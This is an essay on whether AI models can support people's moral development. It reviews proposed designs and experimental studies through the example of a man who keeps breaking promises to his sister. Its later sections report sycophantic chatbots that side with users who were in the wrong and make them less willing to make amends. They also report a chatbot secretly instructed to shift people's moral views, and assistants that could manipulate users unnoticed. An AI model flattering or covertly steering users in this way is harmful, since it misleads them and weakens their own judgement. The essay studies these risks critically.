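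No people took part, the researchers assigned the agents their level of trust, and the agents received no new evidence that could challenge the consensus. The move to the extremes also needs an explanation, since an authority that averaged the opinions would have left the group near 0.5. Perhaps the model gave popular views extra weight when it summarised, as Qiu and colleagues believe language models tend to do, or perhaps it was already biased towards one side.

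For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

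The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals, and found that variety fell after the switches on all six measures. The fall was statistically significant on only two measures, not including the main one (p = 0.07).

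Qiu and colleagues call this moderate support and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version might have attracted different uses, or answered in a way that led to narrower follow-up questions. The measure also tracks what people write about rather than what they believe. Two users who both ask about abortion add little variety even if they disagree completely, and a user could change her mind about abortion while still writing about it. So the data are consistent with a feedback loop, but they do not show that anyone's moral views became locked in.

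The model still shows a real danger for moral learning. Suppose people in 1750 could have consulted an assistant trained on their own opinions. A man who had begun to doubt slavery would have received a fluent summary of his neighbours' defences of it, and might have mistaken that summary for an independent judgement. In the model, a group can still correct itself as long as what its members find out for themselves outweighs what the assistant repeats back to them. Huck found out about Jim for himself by travelling down a river with him, while an assistant trained on his town's opinions would have advised him to turn back.

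## Whether such systems can support people's moral development

Moral development is growth in a person's moral perception, judgement, motivation and character. A system supports it if it improves any of these and the improvement lasts after the system is gone. An assistant that only repeated the opinions of his town would not have helped Huck Finn to grow in this way.

Suppose Paul keeps breaking promises to his sister, Kate, who is raising two children alone. Since January he has promised nine times to look after them for an evening and has cancelled seven times, usually the same afternoon and usually because of work. In that time he has broken only one of 22 promises to his boss. His AI assistant can read his messages and calendar, so it has a record of all this.

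The assistant might help Paul notice more, so that when he types "I'll be there", he realises Kate will plan her week around it. It might improve his reasoning, so that he can tell a good excuse, such as a fever, from a poor one, such as drinks with a client. It might strengthen his motivation, so that Kate's disappointment bothers him for her sake. Or it might improve his conduct, so that he turns up. To find out whether any of these changes was moral development, someone would have to take the assistant away for a few months and see how Paul treats Kate, and perhaps also a new neighbour who starts to rely on him.

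A reminder at noon would probably get Paul to Kate's house more often, and Kate might not care why he came. But if he went back to cancelling as soon as the reminders stopped, he would not have developed morally. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, judge artificial moral advisers by what remains when the person stops using them, and they require the person's motives to have improved. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, puts more weight on people's ability to reach their own decisions. Paul could meet Lara's standard by learning to think clearly about his excuses, but he would also have to care more about Kate to meet the standard Landes and colleagues set.

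The separation test can be too strict. A forgetful man who sets reminders because he hates letting his sister down may need them all his life, even though there is nothing wrong with his motives.

Agreeing with the assistant or being satisfied with it is not a sign of moral development. Paul may accept everything it tells him about Kate because arguing is tiring, or he may enjoy a chat that persuades him she asks too much. An honest conversation about his broken promises would probably be at least partly unpleasant.

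### Showing Paul his own record

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes iSAGE, a system that would further train a language model on one person's own record. The user would choose the contents, such as messages, private reflections, calendar entries and answers to questions about ethics. The model would infer the user's values from their writing and actions, and track how those values change. When the user asked for advice, it would describe what someone who had made the same choices seems to care about most and would probably do now. It would also give a confidence level and list the facts it had used. The user could reject the description, but would have to think about why it was wrong.

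Their example is Alex, who cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. The system detects that her visits are getting further apart and suggests video calls before her trips. It also points out that career has overtaken family among her priorities over the past year, and leaves her to decide whether she wants that.

For Paul, the most useful part would be the comparison between Kate and his boss. He may honestly believe that he is bad with dates, but the record shows that this is true only when his sister is waiting. As Giubilini and colleagues point out, people tend to remember their choices in a flattering way. A record could correct this.

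The proposal has a serious weakness when Paul asks what to do on Saturday. The system might answer that someone with his past choices puts work before family and would probably cancel. That may be an accurate prediction, but it is bad advice and could make Paul more likely to cancel. Giubilini and colleagues mention the danger of self-fulfilling prophecies but don't resolve it. Their main safeguard is that the system explains its answers and Paul can disagree, which protects him only if he wants to act better than he has in the past.

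People can also close a gap between their values and their conduct by changing either one. After reading that he neglects his family, Paul could start visiting Kate, or he could decide that family matters less to him than he thought. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that an assistant working from the user's own principles may become an echo chamber, and can hardly improve someone whose principles are bad. Giubilini and colleagues suggest letting the system consult a second model based on a person the user admires, perhaps a moral philosopher. This would add an outside view, though Paul would still choose the person it came from.

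They also discuss other risks. An environmentalist who learns how far he has fallen short of his ideals might give up on them. People might work only on what the system can measure, or treat moral growth as a game. For example, Paul could raise his rate of kept promises to 100% by never promising Kate anything again. The record might also make a problem that comes largely from his employer's hours look like a flaw in his character. The proposal is theoretical, and Giubilini and colleagues say that nobody had tested the abilities it relies on for use in moral guidance.

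### Asking questions without giving verdicts

With Lara's assistant, SocrAI, Paul would first give a tentative answer about whether to go on Saturday. SocrAI would then check whether his answer was factually accurate, conceptually clear, logically sound and informed by the main ethical theories, but it would never tell him whether to go.

Suppose Paul answers that he may cancel because Kate knows how busy he is. SocrAI might ask how he knows this, and what he means by "busy", since he spent the last cancelled evening in a bar with clients. It might then ask whether Kate could cancel on him for the same reason. Paul could defend his answer or revise it, and after enough of these conversations he should start asking himself such questions. Lara also suggests using virtual reality to help people imagine how others think and feel. For example, Paul might stand in Kate's hall with his coat on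 and read the message he sent her.

Lara argues that such an assistant could do better than a human teacher using the same method, because it would be available at any hour, search more information and have fewer biases of its own. In 2021 he conceded that people were much quicker in conversation, but language models have since removed most of that disadvantage.

The design does less for motivation. Paul may already know that he should turn up. Lara accepts that an assistant concerned only with reasoning would motivate people indirectly, but he expects people to be moved more by conclusions they reach through their own effort than by advice. That is plausible for someone who has been fooling himself, but less so for someone who sees the reasons clearly and still goes to the bar.

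Lara also wants SocrAI to be neutral about values and to hold people only to standards of good reasoning. Paul might meet those standards by deciding that relatives should always forgive each other's cancellations, including Kate's. Lara replies that consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts already rule out many moral positions, and adds that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that gives everyone's interests equal consideration. Paul would then have to notice that a cancelled evening is a far greater loss to Kate than it would be to him. But equal consideration is a moral principle, so SocrAI is not quite as neutral as Lara claims. This is to its credit, because a questioner with no moral commitments would have no reason to bring up what Kate loses.

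### Showing rather than telling

Landes and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If a friend tells you that it is raining, you rely on his word, but if he points at the window, you look and see the rain for yourself. They call advisers that work the first way authority machines and those that work the second way inspiration machines, and they argue that only inspiration machines are likely to improve people morally.

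An authority machine would tell Paul to go on Saturday. His belief that he should go would then depend on the machine's reliability, and he would lose his reason for going if he learned that it often made mistakes. An inspiration machine might show him his last cancellation next to the message Kate sent an hour later, begging a colleague to swap shifts. Paul could then see what he had done, and he would still see it if he stopped trusting the machine.

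Asking questions does not guarantee that a system supports moral development. "Are you sure you want to let her down again?" is phrased as a question but works as an order. A blunt statement such as "Cancelling is right because the client could get you promoted" might make Paul uncomfortable enough to think again, since it states his own reason. Landes and colleagues conclude that the user's attitude matters as much as the wording. The user has to treat the machine's output as worth thinking about, but not as settled.

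Landes and colleagues think that both SocrAI and iSAGE could work this way, but they admit that the right attitude is hard to produce. People like assistants that save them effort, and some already treat chatbots as authorities. One lawyer they cite used a chatbot for a legal brief without checking its output. iSAGE seems especially likely to become an authority, because Paul may assume that a model trained on his whole life knows him better than he does.

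### Taking a machine's word for it

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. It does not provide the understanding that Hills describes, so Paul could accept that he ought to go on Saturday and still not know what to do when Kate asks him to keep her debts secret from their mother.

Landes and colleagues draw on two further arguments. Iskra Fileva argues that people have a duty to use their own moral judgement, because a community corrects its mistakes only if its members think for themselves. Someone who always defers benefits from other people's thinking without contributing any. Robert Howell argues that a person can act well by taking someone else's word for what is right, but does not develop virtue that way, since virtue takes practice. A man who gives up meat only because a philosopher told him to does not yet see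 anything wrong with eating it.

Defenders of moral testimony point out that people take moral advice all the time, often sensibly. In a 2012 paper, Sliwa argued that relying on someone else's moral judgement is no worse in itself than relying on their word about other matters. Someone who suspects that self-interest is distorting his judgement may do better to trust a friend. Paul is in this position. He is a poor judge of his own excuses, so if a sensible friend tells him that drinks with a client are not a good enough reason to cancel, he should probably believe her.

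Deference can also lead to understanding. Giubilini and colleagues quote Aristotle's view that we become just by doing just actions. Paul may see why his visits matter only after he has made a few, and Kate gets her free evening in the meantime. So the objection gives Paul a strong reason not to defer permanently, but only a weak reason not to take advice on a Saturday when he cannot trust himself. This defence requires a reliable adviser, though, and language models have reversed their choices in moral cases when researchers changed only the wording.

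### Skills that nobody practises

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that people who let technology settle moral problems for them may lose the ability to do it themselves. She calls this moral deskilling. Landes and colleagues compare it with navigation, citing 2020 research in which habitual GPS use harmed people's spatial memory. It is often worth losing one skill to gain another, but they deny that this holds for moral skills. In their view, a man who could no longer judge how to treat his sister would have lost part of what makes him a person, and becoming a better cook would not make up for it.

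A machine can also improve the skills of people who study what it does. Landes and colleagues mention professional Go players, who improved after watching AI programs play. Which effect is more likely depends on what the person still has to do. A driver who follows on-screen directions does no navigating, but a Go player who studies a machine's move still has to play the next game alone. Paul would be like the driver if his assistant wrote his apologies to Kate, and more like the Go player if it asked him why he thought she was angry.

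Navigation and Go are only analogies. Paul also makes many moral decisions without using his phone, for instance when one of Kate's children starts to cry, so he would get some practice whatever his assistant did.

### Coaching by constant observation

An assistant has to read a great deal of Paul's correspondence to learn that he treats his boss better than his sister. Giubilini and colleagues propose linking their assistant to email, bank records, social media and fitness trackers. Lara's assistant would monitor users' bodies and surroundings so that it could warn them when hunger, noise or lack of sleep was likely to affect their decisions.

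Giubilini and colleagues reply that people would use such a system voluntarily, with informed consent, and could keep the model on their own devices. That protects Paul reasonably well, but not Kate, who hasn't consented even though his record includes her messages about her divorce and her money. A narrower design could store only the dates of his promises and whether he kept them, but it would miss the message in which she begged for a swap, which would probably move him most.

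Observation also threatens autonomy. Lara warns that an assistant that learns from someone's past behaviour could keep adjusting what it shows them, so subtly that they never notice the pressure. Such an assistant might learn that Paul visits Kate whenever it shows him photographs of their late father. He would keep more promises, but only because the assistant had found a way to manipulate him. Lara rejects designs like this because they bypass the person's own reflection. The assistant he proposes avoids the worst of this problem by arguing with people openly, but its bodily monitoring would give a careless or malicious designer many ways to influence them without their noticing.

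Knowing that the assistant is keeping count could also change Paul's reasons. He might go to Kate's house because the assistant will record the visit, much as a child might stop hitting her brother to keep her pudding. Looking at the record together once a month, instead of getting a comment after every message, might reduce this effect.

### Flattery and willingness to make amends

Much of the evidence about real users concerns assistants that nobody designed to support moral growth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but 11 models of the time found the writer not at fault in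 51% of them on average.

They then ran two experiments on how such support affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply from an AI model that either took their side or said they were in the wrong, as most people on the forum had thought. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 1.45 points less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

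In the other experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The flattering version also less often mentioned the other person or how things might look to them. If Paul used it, he might come away thinking mainly about his own workload.

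The size of these effects is hard to interpret because neither experiment had a neutral comparison. In the live conversations, the researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise, since the researchers had asked about ambiguous conflicts. But the flattering version approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so it was at least realistic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again reported that even one conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility and make amends.

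In both of the original experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. Training a system on Paul's ratings would therefore encourage it to tell him that Kate should be more understanding, and he would probably think the advice was impartial.

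### Advice that works unnoticed

In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed 767 Americans one of these arguments each and asked for their own view of such a dilemma. People's judgements tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said the argument had not influenced their answer. The model is long out of date, but the finding about people may well still hold.

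*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such influence lasts. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that made neutral conversation. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven participants came back about two weeks later and rated the scenarios again.

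The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people whose answers allowed the chatbot to push in both directions.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Made neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The immediate shifts were large, at 1.58 standard deviations towards strictness and 0.74 towards leniency. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation.

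These shifts could have occurred without persuasion, because someone who happens to give an unusually low rating once tends to give a more typical one next time. Since the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, this drift would look like persuasion. The scenarios with neutral conversation would not reveal the drift, because their average mixes high and low first ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to change their minds without finding it any more or less convincing.

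If the effect is real, it clearly shows why a moral standard is needed. The changes lasted after the chatbot had gone, which is part of what moral development requires, but a lasting change could just as easily be a decline. The chatbot decided which side to argue from the participant's rating of an act, so it would have argued for leniency towards any act the participant strongly condemned, however cruel.

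### How well models reason as assistants

Galatolo and colleagues tested language models as moral assistants, breaking the job into steps. Given a dilemma, the assistant lists the possible actions and their likely consequences. It then works out what an abstract value, such as loyalty, requires in that situation and checks each action against that requirement. In Paul's case, loyalty might require him to put an evening that Kate depends on ahead of one that merely helps his career, and going for drinks would fail the check.

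Their test, AMAeval, covers the last two steps. Models judged pieces of reasoning that people had already marked, and produced their own, which a trained classifier marked. The final score averages the two parts and subtracts a penalty for misjudging how convincing an argument is. Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model, averaged 52.2 on judging and 83.4 on producing, for a combined average of 67.8. A penalty of 5.6 brought its final score to about 62 out of 100. The smallest Llama model scored about 25.

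Models were much better at checking an action against a requirement than at working out what a value requires. When they rated how convincing an argument about a value's requirements was, even the best model gave the same rating as the human markers only 42% of the time. An assistant with this weakness could tell Paul that he had broken a rule, but might not recognise a poor account of what loyalty to Kate involves.

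The classifier that scored the models' own reasoning agreed with people only 75% of the time, so a score of 98% does not mean that 98% of the reasoning was sound. Galatolo and colleagues also left out commercial models and those trained to reason at length, and the models they tested are now old. No users took part, so the test cannot show whether an assistant's good reasoning improves its users' reasoning.

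### Trials of Socratic chatbots

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) comes closer to testing Lara's idea, though its subject is not moral. It describes a randomised classroom trial in which students wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. They spent about 30 minutes writing alone and up to an hour revising with a chatbot. One group used a Socratic chatbot that diagnosed weaknesses in their arguments and asked critical questions. The other used an ordinary tutoring chatbot with the same language model and interface. This design isolates the effect of the questioning well, but the whole session lasted about two hours and ended with a questionnaire, so even a clear advantage for the Socratic version would not show that students still reasoned better a month later.

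None of these experiments measured lasting moral development. Cheng and colleagues recorded people's stated intentions immediately after a reply or conversation, and Teng and colleagues recorded a change that lasted two weeks but was not linked to improvement. The claim that Socratic or reflective assistants help people grow morally therefore rests mainly on philosophical argument and analogies with human teaching.

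A better trial would recruit people like Paul and randomly give them a Socratic assistant, a simple reminder or an ordinary chatbot for two months. Three months after taking all three away, the researchers would ask the sisters, who would not know which one their brothers had used, how many promises the brothers had kept. They could also check whether the brothers had become more reliable with other people. If the reminder worked as well as the Socratic assistant while both were in use, but only the Socratic group kept its improvement afterwards, that would be evidence for Lara's approach.

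### Does the helper need to understand morality?

A thing can prompt moral insight without understanding anything. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose coworker jokes that she has messed up her statistics. She thinks back and finds a real mistake, so the joke helps her even though the coworker didn't know about the mistake. Similarly, a bare list of cancelled evenings might be enough to shame Paul. Galatolo and colleagues add that the validity of moral reasoning doesn't depend on who produces it, so an assistant can give valid advice without being an ethical agent.

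But Paul has to judge whether the reasoning is valid, and he is using the assistant because he judges such things badly. A skilled reader can pick out the sound arguments from a mix of good and bad ones, but Paul will probably pick those that suit him. He needs an assistant that reaches the right answers for good reasons, and whose advice doesn't change when he describes his excuses more kindly.

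Someone also has to decide what to ask about. Paul's record contains seven broken promises to Kate and perhaps 40 broken resolutions to go to the gym. A system that looks only for gaps between his words and his conduct would raise the gym first. If he had never claimed to care about Kate, it would find no gap there. The helper can see that the broken promises matter more than the broken resolutions only if it recognises that someone else was relying on him.

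The case would be different if Kate had plenty of money and an excellent babysitter, and got Paul to make promises by telling him he was a bad brother. A good friend would then ask him why he keeps agreeing, rather than why he keeps cancelling. A system that had learned only that broken promises are bad would help Kate bully him. Telling the two cases apart takes at least some of the abilities Hills lists, such as drawing a new conclusion when the reasons change.

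People can supply some of this judgement themselves. Paul could choose Kate as the subject, a psychologist could write the questions, and the assistant would only have to keep the record and ask the questions at a suitable time. A good record and good questions may well be enough for someone who already loves his sister and has been avoiding the facts. They would help the man who enjoys humiliating his colleague much less, because his record is consistent with his wants and he can calmly answer every question about them. To help him, the assistant would have to raise the colleague's suffering as a reason to stop, although nothing he has chosen suggests that he would count it as one.
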